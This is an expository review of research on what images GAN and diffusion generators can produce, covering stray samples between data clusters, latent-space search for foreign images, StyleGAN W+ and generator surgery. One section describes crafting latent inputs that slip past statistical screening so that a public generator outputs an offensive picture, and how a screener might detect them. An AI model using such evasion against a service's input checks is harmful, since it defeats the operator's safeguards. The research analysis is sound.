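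The collapse at k = 2 probably has a second cause. The images within a single class vary in many more than two ways, so a two-dimensional sheet of outputs misses most of them, with or without gaps. To separate the two effects, the researchers made the synthetic dataset in the last row using a GAN that takes a class label and only three latent coordinates, which limits each class to at most three dimensions. They then trained ordinary GANs on this dataset. Precision still rose from 60.3% at k = 4 to 70.2% at k = 8. The dimension of the classes cannot easily explain that gain, but the difficulty of fitting ten clusters into the latent space can. The much larger jump between k = 2 and k = 4 could have either cause.

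The theory also predicts that the curves should flatten at k = m − 1, but the fit is loose if the clusters are the labelled classes. MNIST and CIFAR-10 level off at around 10 to 12 dimensions, close to the predicted 9. But CIFAR-3 should flatten at 2 and keeps improving past 12, while CIFAR-100 should need 99 and gains little after 32. The number of labels is a poor estimate of the number of clusters, since horses may form several clusters and several kinds of tree may together form one. MNIST and CIFAR-10 also differ by 20 points in precision, even though each has ten classes.

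The cells of a simplicial cluster are convex and have flat sides, so if a trained model arranges its latent space this way, a linear classifier should be able to predict an image's class from its latent vector. The classifier's accuracy was 90% on MNIST, 64% on CIFAR-10 and 25% on CIFAR-100, where guessing would get 1%. Points on a straight line between two latent vectors of the same class kept that class 99%, 74% and 42% of the time on the same three datasets. Training seems to find something like the optimal arrangement when there are few classes, but the resemblance is weak when there are a hundred.

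Tanielian and colleagues looked for the places where the generator crosses gaps in the data. If stray samples come from these gaps, they should come from inputs where the generator is steep, meaning that a small change in the input changes the output a lot. The researchers ranked MNIST samples by local steepness, and the steepest included ambiguous shapes between a 0 and a 6. Discarding the steepest fifth raised precision from 91.2% to 93.3% and lowered recall from 93.7% to 91.8%. Those figures imply that this removed about two fifths of the samples outside the estimated support, twice what random discarding would remove, but left most of them in place.

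### How much depends on the assumptions

The theorems assume gaps between clusters of data, and photographs may not have any. Salmona and colleagues call it an open problem whether natural images form separated clusters, and suggest that GANs may do well on CelebA because faces form a single cluster. If real images connect two groups continuously, even if sparsely, a generator can move between them without leaving the support of the data, and precision can in principle be 1.

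As the example on the line shows, a rare cluster adds fewer strays than a common one, because its border can lie in the tail of the Gaussian. A generator can also drop clusters altogether, which is called mode collapse. This raises precision but lowers recall. When Salmona and colleagues forced a GAN's Lipschitz constant below 1 on two well-separated clusters, it mostly produced just one of them. So a GAN with few strays may have learned less of the data.

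"Unavoidable" means that the share of strays is above zero, but the minimum can be small when L is large. With two clusters and D/L = 0.001, it is only 0.04%. The theorems do not determine how large L, the generator's steepness, will be after training. The published bound also assumes that L is large relative to D, since otherwise the layers are so thick that they cover whole cells.

The premise of a connected input doesn't hold for every generator. A class label is a discrete input, so a generator that receives one can switch from horses to cars without producing images in between. The label doesn't remove gaps within a class, however. Tanielian and colleagues point to soap bubbles in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as a class varied enough to have such gaps.

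### Fewer strays, wider reach

Latent dimension has opposite effects on sampling and on search. Increasing it from 2 to 12 cut the share of CIFAR-10 samples outside the estimated support from 94% to 26%. But under the covering bound, search can reach more targets at a given steepness only if the latent dimension is larger.

The generator that Issenhuth and colleagues construct rarely produces stray samples, but it can produce a wide range of them. It maps a small region of latent space near the origin, where all the cells meet, to every possible blend of the m cluster centres. A search can target this region directly, but random draws rarely land in it. With 10 clusters and 9 latent dimensions, about one draw in 1,800 lands within distance 1 of the origin. With 101 clusters and 100 dimensions, the chance is around 10⁻⁸⁰.

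These theorems also cover only strays that lie between clusters, such as a shape between a 0 and a 6. They don't imply that a face generator will produce a digit at random.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model is also a continuous function of Gaussian noise, if the noise added during sampling counts as part of the input. The theorems therefore apply to it, but its L can be huge, because each step multiplies the stretching of the steps before it. A thousand steps that each stretch distances by 1% can together stretch them by a factor of about 21,000. In experiments by Salmona and colleagues, a diffusion model produced fewer samples between two clusters than the GAN did, even though the network it applied at each step had a smaller Lipschitz constant than the GAN's generator.

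Stray samples still occur. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model on three narrow clusters of numbers centred at 1, 2 and 3, then drew 100 million samples to see the gaps between clusters clearly. Some samples fell in the gaps, though fewer did with more training data or more sampling steps. On simple drawings, about 5% of samples broke a rule that every training image obeyed, for instance by showing two squares when no training image had more than one.

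Aithal and colleagues trace the stray samples to the way the network approximates the score, which is the direction in which the probability density rises fastest. The network learns the score in order to remove noise. Between two clusters, the true score switches abruptly from pointing at one to pointing at the other. The network learns a smoother version, and some samples end up in the region where this version doesn't point clearly at either cluster. When the researchers replaced the network with the true score, the stray samples disappeared.

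In a GAN with a fixed Lipschitz constant L, moving clusters apart lengthens the crossing between them and makes stray samples more common. But when Aithal and colleagues moved the third cluster in a diffusion model's training data from 3 to 4, the model produced far fewer samples in the gap next to it.

Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, derive a bound that fits this. At a distance δ from a dense region of the data, the model's density is at least

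C · exp(−Sδ − Kδ²/2)

where C is the lowest density on the region's edge, S is the largest size of the learned score and K is the score's own Lipschitz constant. The reason is that the score is the slope of the log-density, so a limited slope limits how fast the density can drop. This minimum shrinks quickly with distance, and it is higher for a smoother score. It does not prove that a sharper score reduces strays, since the actual density could lie well above the minimum. The evidence for that is experimental. In a one-dimensional test, stronger regularisation and smaller training sets both smoothed the score and produced more strays, and a training penalty on smoothness cut them by up to about 25% on image datasets.

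## Experiments that vary the training set and the latent dimension of GANs

In theory, a generator might reproduce foreign images more closely if it has a longer latent vector, which carries more information, or if its training data vary along more directions, which gives the network more patterns to combine. Pasquini and colleagues tested both factors together in 2019, using the kind of search that produced a digit from a face generator. The study is now mainly of historical interest because its networks and images are tiny by today's standards, but no later study seems to have varied both factors and measured the error on foreign targets.

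### The search objective

For a target image x, the search looks for the latent vector z that minimises

MSE(G(z), x) + ρ(z)

where ρ(z) is a penalty on inputs that do not look like draws from the prior:

ρ(z) = Σᵢ ωᵢ (mᵢ(z) − μᵢ)²

The ith sample moment, mᵢ(z), is the average of the coordinates of z after each is raised to the power i. Its expected value under the prior is μᵢ, and ωᵢ is a weight. For a standard Gaussian, the first four values of μᵢ are 0, 1, 0 and 3. The second moment equals the squared length of z divided by its dimension, so a vector of length 40 in 100 dimensions has a second moment of 16, far above the expected 1.

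Creswell and Bharath had penalised the mean and spread of the coordinates. Pasquini and colleagues added higher moments because many distributions share the same mean and variance. They matched four moments for a Gaussian prior and six for a uniform prior on [−1, 1]. For the uniform prior, they also clipped each coordinate to that interval.

### Eighteen generators and 128 targets

All the generators in the main experiment are DCGANs, a standard convolutional design from 2015. The researchers trained one for each combination of three training sets (CIFAR-10, SVHN and ColorMNIST), three latent dimensions (100, 256 and 512) and two priors. ColorMNIST is their set of handwritten digits on random background colours.

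The targets are 32 random images from each of four other datasets: Omniglot (handwritten characters), CelebA (faces), UT-Zap50K (shoes), and Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet). The Tiny ImageNet images come only from classes that do not occur in CIFAR-10. Every image is 32×32 pixels in colour, so the latent vector has 3% to 17% as many numbers as the image it has to reproduce.

With the Gaussian prior, the average errors over all 128 targets were as follows. The decibel figures are the average MSE converted to PSNR, which is not quite the same as averaging the PSNR of each image.

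| Training set | k = 100 | k = 256 | k = 512 | Error at 100 ÷ error at 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0106 (19.7 dB) | 0.0051 (22.9 dB) | 0.0037 (24.3 dB) | 2.9 |
| SVHN | 0.0186 (17.3 dB) | 0.0114 (19.4 dB) | 0.0095 (20.2 dB) | 2.0 |
| ColorMNIST | 0.0631 (12.0 dB) | 0.0529 (12.8 dB) | 0.0437 (13.6 dB) | 1.4 |

Increasing the latent dimension lowered the error for every training set, and the training sets ranked in the same order by error at every latent dimension. The typical error per pixel value ranged from 0.06 for the best generator to 0.25 for the worst. Pasquini and colleagues judged that the CIFAR-10 and SVHN generators gave valid reconstructions of the targets shown in the paper, and that the ColorMNIST generator failed even with 512 latent dimensions.

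The effect of latent dimension also depends on the training set. Increasing the dimension from 100 to 512 cut the error 2.9-fold for the CIFAR-10 generator but only 1.4-fold for the ColorMNIST generator. Even with 100 dimensions, the CIFAR-10 generator had a quarter of the error of the ColorMNIST generator with 512. Extra dimensions could make up for the difference between the two photographic training sets, since the SVHN generator with 512 dimensions had slightly lower error than the CIFAR-10 generator with 100.

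This interaction depends on measuring improvement as a ratio, or equivalently in decibels. In raw MSE, ColorMNIST gained the most from the extra dimensions, with a drop of 0.019 against 0.007 for CIFAR-10, because its error was higher to begin with. The data therefore support the narrow claim that ColorMNIST still did poorly with 512 dimensions better than they support a general rule that extra latent dimensions help more when the training data are varied.

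Dropping the penalty ρ lowered the error by 17% to 27% on CIFAR-10 and by 36% to 45% on the other two sets. The pattern stayed the same: going from 100 to 512 latent dimensions still gave improvements of 3.3-fold, 2.2-fold and 1.6-fold. The penalty therefore reduces accuracy somewhat but does not cause the differences between training sets.

### Pixel entropy as the explanation

Pasquini and colleagues attribute the ranking of the training sets to their variety, which they estimated as Shannon entropy on a sample of 210 images from each set. If p_c is the share of pixels with colour c, the entropy in bits is

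H = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c

and 2^H is the number of equally common colours that would give the same entropy. CIFAR-10 came out highest and ColorMNIST lowest, the reverse of their order by error. The researchers call this a strong dependence. With three training sets, however, any unrelated quantity has a one in six chance of producing the same order.

The sample is also small for this purpose. A set of 210 images has about 215,000 pixels, while there are 16.8 million possible colours. If the calculation counts whole colours, as the paper's description suggests, no dataset can score above 17.7 bits. The estimate for ColorMNIST is also distorted because each image has a single background colour, so the sample contains at most 210 background colours. Doubling the sample size would add nearly a bit to the estimate even if the dataset stayed the same.

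Entropy also doesn't depend on where the pixels are. For a linear generator, flat backgrounds add only three independent directions to the data, one per colour channel, however many colours they take. This small number of directions may explain ColorMNIST's failure better than its entropy does. Training on only flat colours and pen strokes does little to teach a generator the gradual shading of a face or a shoe.

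### Generators that take a class label

A generator that receives a class label along with z might be harder to misuse, because the label ties its output to one kind of object. To test this, Pasquini and colleagues trained ACGANs, whose discriminator also has to name the class of each image. In their scenario, the owner of the model picks the class at random and the attacker can change only z. They ran the search for every target under each of the ten classes and averaged the errors:

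| Training set and prior | k = 100 | k = 256 | k = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian | 0.0235 | 0.0131 | 0.0091 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 0.0196 | 0.0095 | 0.0059 |
| SVHN, Gaussian | 0.0267 | 0.0169 | 0.0163 |
| SVHN, uniform | 0.0247 | 0.0163 | 0.0137 |

They left out ColorMNIST, which had already failed in the easier setting.

Fixing the label raised the error, but the search still succeeded, and the owner's choice of class made little difference. With the Gaussian prior, the error was 2.2 to 2.6 times that of the generators without labels on CIFAR-10, and 1.4 to 1.7 times on SVHN. On CIFAR-10, fixing the label raised the error about as much as cutting the latent dimension from 512 to a little over 100.

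The higher error fits the idea that variety matters, since each label covers only a tenth of the training images. But ACGAN training also uses a different loss, which could also raise the error. The comparison with ColorMNIST is more informative. A CIFAR-10 generator confined to one class and 100 latent dimensions still had about half the error of the ColorMNIST generator with all ten digits and 512 dimensions. The CIFAR-10 generator shares its weights across classes, so it has learned from the whole dataset, but it doesn't need to generate many kinds of object to approximate an image from outside that dataset.

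Pasquini and colleagues also conclude that the choice of prior makes no relevant difference. That is a fair reading for the generators without labels, because errors under the two priors differ by at most 14% and neither prior is always better. One comparison is unusable because the published rows for CIFAR-10 with a uniform prior are identical to six decimal places at 100 and 256 dimensions, both with and without the penalty. Somebody apparently copied a row by mistake, since the value looks right for 100 dimensions and much too high for 256. The Gaussian figures are unaffected.

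With class labels, the uniform prior gave the lower error in all six comparisons, by 4% to 35%. The difference may come from the search, because the researchers matched a different number of moments for each prior and clipped the coordinates only for the uniform one. It may also be due to chance, because they trained only one network for each combination.

### What else differs between the training sets

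All three training sets have ten classes, so the number of classes cannot explain the results, but the sets differ in almost every other way. CIFAR-10 consists of photographs of animals and vehicles, and 96 of the 128 targets are also photographs. The other 32 are Omniglot characters, which are closest in style to ColorMNIST. The published averages pool all four kinds of target, so a reader cannot tell whether ColorMNIST did better on the drawn characters or whether CIFAR-10's lead comes from Tiny ImageNet. Either result would suggest that similarity of content, rather than variety, explains the differences in performance.

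Some of the generators may also have learned their own training data badly. Pasquini and colleagues report no measure of sample quality and no errors for held-out images from each training set. The way a GAN is trained can greatly change its error, even when the data and latent dimension stay the same. In an extended version of their paper, Creswell and Bharath compared GANs trained in different ways on the same Omniglot characters, and the error on unseen alphabets ranged from 0.082 to 0.588.

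A high error can also come from the search itself. Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery*, ran latent searches on a face generator and counted a result as a success if its MSE was below 0.1. Restarting the search from ten random inputs raised the success rate from 68% to 98%. For a DCGAN they had trained on photographs of bedrooms, the search did about as badly on the generator's own outputs (median error 0.0703) as on held-out photographs (0.0710). The generator can produce its own outputs by definition, so the error on them came from the search. Pasquini and colleagues describe a single random start and no test on the generator's own outputs, so the ColorMNIST generator may be unable to produce the targets, or its latent space may just be hard to search.

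Results for the same design also vary widely between laboratories. Webster and colleagues' DCGAN for CIFAR-10 recovered its own outputs almost perfectly but had a median error of 0.228 on held-out CIFAR-10 images. Their pixel values may run from −1 to 1, which would inflate that figure fourfold, but even after correcting for this, the error would be over five times what Pasquini and colleagues report for foreign images at 100 dimensions. The gap is larger than the whole effect of latent dimension in the 2019 experiment. Differences in training, optimiser or latent dimension could explain it, but nobody has traced the cause.

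The evidence on latent dimension is stronger because the comparison keeps the training set and targets fixed, and the error falls in every usable case. But the comparison lacks a control. Raising k also adds weights to the generator's first layer and gives the search more variables to adjust, regardless of what the network has learned. Running the same search on an untrained network, or on a linear generator fitted to the same images, would show how much of the gain depends on training a GAN.

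Nor is varied data sufficient. Pasquini and colleagues mention that some GANs with a ResNet architecture resisted the search even after training on CIFAR-10.

### How much a low pixel error means

At 32×32 pixels, an image can have a low mean squared error (MSE) even if its subject is wrong. Most of the shoes in UT-Zap50K stand on plain white, so matching the background is enough to avoid much of the error. The problem is worse for thin characters. If ink covers a tenth of the picture, a blank page has an MSE of 0.1, and a flat grey of the best shade has 0.09. The ColorMNIST generator's average of 0.063 at 100 dimensions is not far below that. Pasquini and colleagues print examples in which the targets are easy to recognise, but no classifier or panel of viewers judged the full set.

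In the larger face generator from their opening demonstration, they interpolated linearly between a random latent input, which gives a face, and an input that gives a digit. Along the way, the black of the hair and the reflection on the forehead deformed into the digit and its background. When both inputs produced foreign images, no face appeared between them. The network seems to assemble a digit from light and dark regions that normally belong to a face, without having any representation of digits. *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space* (2020) similarly says that a face generator that reproduces a car "merely draws the pixels".

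### Inputs that pass as ordinary

Pasquini and colleagues considered a practical attack in which someone with a copy of the generator makes a public service that screens its inputs produce an offensive picture. They mainly checked the latent vectors with the Anderson-Darling test, which compares the distribution of a vector's coordinates with the prior and gives extra weight to the tails. At a significance level of 5%, between 99% and 100% of the vectors passed for every generator, and two other standard tests led to the same decisions.

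That pass rate is implausibly high for genuine draws. A test at the 5% level rejects one genuine draw in twenty, so about six of 128 should fail, and the chance that none does is about one in 700. The penalty pulls every moment towards its expected value, whereas the moments of genuine draws scatter around it. With 100 coordinates, for example, the fourth moment of a genuine Gaussian draw has an expected value of 3 and a standard deviation of about 1. A service could not reject any single vector on these grounds, but it could suspect a user whose inputs never fail.

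All these tests treat the vector as a sample of independent numbers, so shuffling the coordinates leaves the result unchanged, even though it can change the image completely. *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (Hwang, Kim and Sung, 2025) makes this criticism of moment penalties in general, which constrain the distribution of individual values but not the relations between them. In experiments with FLUX, a text-to-image model whose latent has 65,536 coordinates, pictures of a car were visibly degraded when the latent values had the right distribution but the wrong frequency spectrum. Adding a penalty on the spectrum helped keep optimised latents close to genuine noise.

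A vector of 100 coordinates gives a screener less to test, because it is only one observation of any joint pattern, and the screener needs to know in advance which pattern to look for. One such pattern would be an unusual component along a particular direction in latent space. For a Gaussian draw, the component along any fixed direction follows a standard Gaussian, so a value of 5 would be very rare. If the inputs that produce handwritten characters all had a component of 5 along some direction, a screener that knew the direction could reject them, even though every coordinate looked normal. Such directions may exist, because when Pasquini and colleagues plotted their vectors in two dimensions, most were spread evenly among ordinary draws, but those for Omniglot characters clustered in one region.

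The researchers point out that a service can run the generator and inspect the picture, so their result concerns only a screening method that takes less compute.

### Studies since 2019

Follow-up work has mostly varied either the training set or the latent dimension, but not both, or measured something other than the error on foreign targets. The security survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data* (2021) describes the moment-matching search as a way to attack a generator but adds no new measurements of either factor.

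Padala, Das and Gujar (2020), in *Effect of Input Noise Dimension in GANs*, varied the latent dimension from 2 to as many as 1,000 on handwritten digits and faces. They scored random samples by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of classifier features for generated and real images. Results were very poor with 2 dimensions, but on the digits they barely changed between 10 and 1,000. In the 2019 search, however, the error was still falling between 256 and 512 dimensions for all three training sets. Extra latent dimensions that don't improve typical samples can evidently still help a search. But on one-dimensional synthetic data, a simple GAN got much worse once the latent dimension passed 20.

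*Noise Dimension of GAN* (2024) criticises that experiment as purely empirical and derives a bound on the number of latent dimensions a GAN needs when its inputs have limited precision. The bound is for reproducing the training distribution, so it gives no prediction for targets outside that distribution.

Autoencoders, in which an encoder supplies the latent vector without a search, provide evidence on each factor separately. In *Geometric instability of out of distribution data across autoencoder architecture* (2022), autoencoders trained on handwritten digits turned out-of-distribution inputs into digits when the latent dimension was low. With enough dimensions, the output was no longer a digit but still did not faithfully copy the input. *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* (2022) describes the extreme case, in which the latent space is so large that the network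 learns to copy any input.

*Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (2021) finds that autoencoders tend to reproduce outliers that lie between clusters of training data or are made of familiar parts. This suggests a more specific explanation than entropy. A varied training set helps when it surrounds the target or contains its parts, but other kinds of variety may not help.

The effects of training-data diversity and latent dimension are harder to separate in large GANs, because designers increase both together. *High-Resolution GAN Inversion for Degraded Images in Large Diverse Datasets* (2023) compares an earlier StyleGAN, which uses 18 latent vectors for a 1024×1024 image, with StyleGAN-XL, which needs 37 for a 512×512 image because its training set, ImageNet, is so varied. The larger latent space was harder to search, and existing inversion methods gave unsatisfactory results.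 More varied data may therefore widen a generator's range while making any particular image in it harder to find. The inversion test in the original *StyleGAN-XL* (2022) paper used 5,000 held-out ImageNet pictures, so it did not include images from outside the training distribution.

In *Diverse Rare Sample Generation with Pretrained GANs*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2024) used a similar search to find unusual images within the training distribution. They optimised the inputs of a fixed face generator to make the output improbable under a density model, but accepted only images inside the estimated support of the real data, to exclude the kind of images that Pasquini and colleagues were looking for. The share of faces with hats rose from 7.8% to 11.0%, and that of people over 70 from 0.20% to 0.45%.

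By 2025, inversion research had spread well beyond GANs, and the survey *Image Inversion* (2025) also covers diffusion models. Two recent studies apply a fixed GAN to images from outside its training domain, but neither compares generators with different latent dimensions trained on data of different diversity. *Geometry Preserving Loss Functions Promote Improved Adaptation of Blackbox Generative Model* (2026) maps images from a new domain into a face-style generator's enlarged input space to adapt the generator. *High-Fidelity Image Inpainting with Multimodal Guided GAN Inversion* (2025) trains a new encoder to fill in missing parts of images from unseen domains.

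*Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (De Mitri, Wang and Huber, 2025) benchmarks GANs as the training set shrinks, which changes the amount of data and only incidentally its variety. *Quantum-Assisted Generative Anomaly Detection* (2026) is closer in method, since it refines the latent inputs of fixed GANs, compares two priors and repeats everything over ten random seeds, a repetition that the 2019 study lacked. But all its generators learn from images of harmless computer programs, and it evaluates them by how well they help detect malicious ones.

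## Experiments that enlarge the input of a fixed generator

GANs with different latent dimensions have to be trained separately, so their weights differ too. A more controlled test keeps one trained generator and gives the search more numbers to adjust. Because the training data and weights stay the same, any improvement has to come from the larger input. Where the extra numbers enter the network still matters, because some entry points bypass layers that normally restrict the output.

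### One vector for each layer of StyleGAN

In StyleGAN, a GAN design from 2018, a small mapping network first turns the latent vector of 512 numbers into a second vector of the same length, called w. The main network then builds an image in 18 layers, raising the resolution from 4×4 to 1024×1024. Each layer uses w to set the strength of its features. In normal use, all 18 layers receive the same w.

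Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019), in *Image2StyleGAN*, used a StyleGAN trained on photographs of faces to try to reproduce 25 pictures, five each of faces, cats, dogs, cars and paintings. Searching for a single 512-number vector w did not give reasonable results. They then searched for a separate vector for each layer, which raised the number of free inputs to 9,216. The image still has 341 times as many numbers as this extended latent space, known as W+. With W+, the face generator reproduced all five kinds of picture, though the faces came out best.

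The search minimised pixel error plus a perceptual loss, which compares the features that an image classifier computes for the two pictures. These are the average results for searches that started from the vector of the average face:

| Target | Final loss (×10⁵) | Distance from the average face in latent space |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.31 | 31 |
| Cat | 0.75 | 71 |
| Dog | 0.92 | 75 |
| Car | 1.39 | 83 |
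| Painting | 3.53 | 104 |

The inputs for faces lie close together, while those for other pictures are scattered around them at two to three times the distance. The loss is only a rough guide to how much a picture differs from the training data, since a painting full of fine texture may be hard for any generator to match. The loss also depends on the subject's position. A face shifted 140 pixels to the right had a loss of 0.78, about the same as a picture of a cat.

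Abdal and colleagues tested whether any network with this architecture could produce a car, given 9,216 free numbers, by running the same search on a StyleGAN with random weights. They found that good results required the trained weights, though they show this only in example pictures and report no losses. The result still suggests that training on faces produces features that are also useful for generating cars, presumably edges, shading and texture.

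The search loss also affected the results. With pixel error alone, the search matched the general colours of a car or a painting but drifted towards the average face. Adding the perceptual loss largely prevented this drift, with the same generator and inputs. Pasquini and colleagues used pixel error in their DCGAN searches, so the search might also have caused some of their failures.

Even the better search was imperfect. Abdal and colleagues fed its results back in as new targets seven times, and the pictures gradually lost detail. The generator had produced every target after the first, so the search caused the loss.

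### Blends, layers and other training sets

If the generator had a general representation of cars, an input halfway between the inputs for two cars should also produce a car. Such blends looked excellent for pairs of faces but failed for pairs of non-face pictures, whether or not the two came from the same class. The outlines of human faces appeared in blends of non-face pictures from different classes. This is not a general rule, because Pasquini and colleagues used a different generator and saw no faces between two foreign images.

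Abdal and colleagues conjecture that the early layers still create a face-like structure and that the later layers paint over it. This fits another of their tests, in which they combined the first nine vectors of one picture with the last nine, which control the finer resolutions, of another. Colours and textures transferred well, but when the first picture was not a face, it lost much of its shape. The shape of a non-face object therefore seems to depend partly on the fine layers, which mostly add detail in a face.

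StyleGANs trained on cars, cats and bedrooms gave clearly worse results than the face generator, even when the car generator had to reproduce a car. A lack of inputs probably doesn't explain this. The cat generator makes 256×256 images and has 14 layers, so it has one input for every 27 numbers in the image, compared with one for every 341 in the face generator.

Abdal and colleagues attribute the face generator's better results to the quality of its training pictures, which are sharp and carefully aligned, unlike those used for the other generators. Cars and bedrooms photographed from all angles are arguably more varied than aligned faces, so this result seems to conflict with the idea that more varied training data lets a generator produce a wider range of images. But the generators also differ in resolution and in how well they learned their own data, and the comparison uses only a few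 pictures per generator.

### Inputs in badly behaved regions

Tov, Alaluf and colleagues (2021), in *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation*, point out that W+ relaxes two restrictions. Different layers can receive different vectors, and the vectors can be ones that the mapping network would never produce. The failed search for a single w did not have the second restriction either, because the algorithm did not keep w near the mapping network's outputs. The success of W+ therefore depends on giving different vectors to different layers.

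That freedom can make the results harder to edit. Tov and colleagues generated a car from an ordinary w and then searched for a W+ input that reproduced it. The two pictures looked alike, but edits that worked on the original, such as moving w in a direction that changes one attribute, warped the shape of the copy. They describe a trade-off in which inputs close to the ones StyleGAN trained with reproduce a given picture less accurately but give results that look more realistic and are easier to edit.

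*Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space* measures how far from the true input a search can end. The researchers generated faces from known W+ inputs and then tried to recover those inputs from the pictures. An unrestricted search ended at an average distance of 228 from the true input, although the pictures matched well. Penalizing inputs that would be improbable in normal use cut the distance to 31 without making the pictures match less closely. So a large input space can contain many widely separated inputs for the same picture, and a search based only on matching the picture does not favor the inputs that are probable in normal use.

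The penalty raised the perceptual error for real photographs of faces from 0.15 to 0.20, but it also made blends more realistic. When 22 people compared the midpoints of blends made with and without the penalty, they preferred the penalised version 90% of the time for faces and 70% of the time overall.

The W+ experiments therefore show only what the generator can produce for someone who can feed vectors directly into its layers. A service that accepts only the original 512-number latent vector, and passes it through the mapping network, would give all 18 layers the same vector.

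### Removing a generator's early blocks

Another way to enlarge the input is to discard the first layers of the network and search over the values they would have passed on. *GAN Inversion for Out-of-Range Images with Geometric Transformations* (Kang, Kim and Cho, 2021) did this for StyleGAN's coarsest layers. Kang, Kim and Cho replaced the output of those layers with a freely adjustable 8×8 or 16×16 grid of features and kept separate vectors for the finer layers. Shifting the grid sideways shifts the picture, so this generator can reproduce the off-centre and rotated faces that W+ handles badly. As with W+, an unrestricted search found inputs that gave accurate pictures but did not respond properly to edits, so they had to add penalties to prevent this.

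Smedemark-Margulies, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Generator Surgery for Compressed Sensing*, studied the same idea across several designs. Write the complete generator as G₀(z₀) = G_c(B(z₀)), where B is the first c blocks and G_c is the rest. After training, they remove B and search over z_c, the input to G_c. For any target x,

min over z_c of ‖x − G_c(z_c)‖ ≤ min over z₀ of ‖x − G_c(B(z₀))‖ = min over z₀ of ‖x − G₀(z₀)‖

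The left side is the representation error after surgery, and the right side is the error before it. The inequality holds because the search can still choose any values that B could have produced, and many others. The same argument applies to W+ because the search can make all 18 vectors equal. In both cases, the representation error cannot rise, but the inequality does not determine how far it falls, and a search in the larger space may still do worse.

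The experiments used three generators trained on CelebA faces: a DCGAN for 64×64 images, and a VAE and a GAN called BEGAN for 128×128 images. The test pictures were 100 CelebA faces not in the training set and 100 pictures of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset. For each generator, the researchers chose how many blocks to remove by testing on a separate set of faces. They removed one block from the DCGAN and the VAE, and two from BEGAN.

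When the search used the whole target image, surgery improved the reconstructions by roughly 10 dB for all three designs on both image sets. Surgery also helped in the main experiments, which used compressed sensing, even with few measurements, although the recovery theorem requires more measurements as the input grows.

The study also tested BEGAN on its own outputs, a control that the 2019 DCGAN experiment lacked. The complete generator reproduced those outputs at 55.7 dB but its training faces at only 20.5 dB. The search clearly works on this generator, so the poor score on faces mostly reflects representation error. Six times as many restarts and four times as many steps did not improve the complete generator's results in compressed sensing. After surgery, the score for training faces rose to 42.3 dB, which means the squared error fell by a factor of about 150. The score for BEGAN's own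 outputs fell to 45.1 dB even though it can still produce them exactly, so the larger space is somewhat harder to search.

These gains are less surprising given how large the new inputs are. After surgery, the DCGAN's input has 8,192 numbers, two thirds as many as the 12,288 in its image, and BEGAN's has five sixths as many as its image. Even a linear generator with a quarter as many inputs as the image has numbers can capture most of a smooth picture.

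A BEGAN with random weights did considerably worse after the same surgery, so training did contribute. But an untrained network of another design, whose weights the researchers fitted to each picture, did about as well as the trained BEGAN when both had a similar number of adjustable values. The range of pictures that a generator with this many inputs can produce may therefore depend little on the particular pictures it trained on.

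### Where the preference for faces sits

Without surgery, BEGAN often put face-like shapes into COCO scenes that contained no faces. After surgery, it no longer did, and the COCO pictures improved about as much as the CelebA ones. Smedemark-Margulies and colleagues suggest that much of the bias towards the training data sits in the early blocks. In their account, the early blocks arrange the large parts of a picture into a face, and the later blocks can turn almost any arrangement into edges and textures. Abdal and colleagues reached a similar view from their work with StyleGAN.

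The similar gains only weakly support this. If the early blocks mainly forced pictures to look like faces, removing them should help everyday scenes more than faces, whereas the larger input alone could produce similar gains for both. The vanishing faces are better evidence, but they too might vanish because a larger input can match any picture more closely. Enlarging the input by the same amount at a later point in the network, while keeping the early blocks, would help separate the two explanations.

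The researchers also applied surgery to BigGAN, a much larger GAN trained on ImageNet. They took 20 pictures from COCO and CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution set of faces, and either hid some of the pixels or shrank the picture before the search. The complete BigGAN scored only 13 to 20 dB, and surgery added 3 to 10 dB. The low starting scores suggest that training on a thousand classes is not enough for a generator to reproduce everyday photographs. However, scores varied widely between pictures, so the search may have failed on some of them.

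After surgery, the generator can no longer produce sensible random samples. In the complete network, the early blocks turn Gaussian noise into the patterns of values that the later blocks were trained to process. Random numbers fed straight into the later blocks lack those patterns, so the resulting pictures are poor. Sampling would require a new prior that matches the removed blocks' outputs.

The researchers also tried to get the larger input by training the DCGAN and BEGAN without the first block from the start, but every run suffered mode collapse across a range of settings. In these designs, then, the blocks that limit what a search can reach are also needed for training and sampling to work.

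### Text from a single input vector

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, uses 4,096 numbers per token. The model then predicts the next token, adds it to the text and repeats. If it always picks the most probable token, its output is a fixed function of its input, like an image generator's.

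Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, replaced the whole prompt with one vector that need not correspond to any word. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted the vector for up to 5,000 steps to make a chosen text as probable as possible. For each model, they looked for the longest text whose tokens it predicted with at least 99% accuracy.

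The experiments used three kinds of text. The first was old books, which the models had probably seen in training. The second was fan fiction published after October 2024, too late for the models to have seen it. The third was sequences of words drawn at random from a list of 100,000, which have practically no chance of occurring in any training set.

| Model | Numbers in the vector | Tokens, books | Tokens, new fan fiction | Tokens, random words | Information gain, books (bits) | Information gain, random words (bits) |
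|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 80 | 80 | 65 | 396 | 501 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 160 | 192 | 139 | 793 | 1,108 |
| Mamba-1.4B | 2,048 | 512 | – | 288 | 1,600 | 2,062 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 512 | 512 | 316 | 2,120 | 2,265 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,568 | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 | 4,541 |

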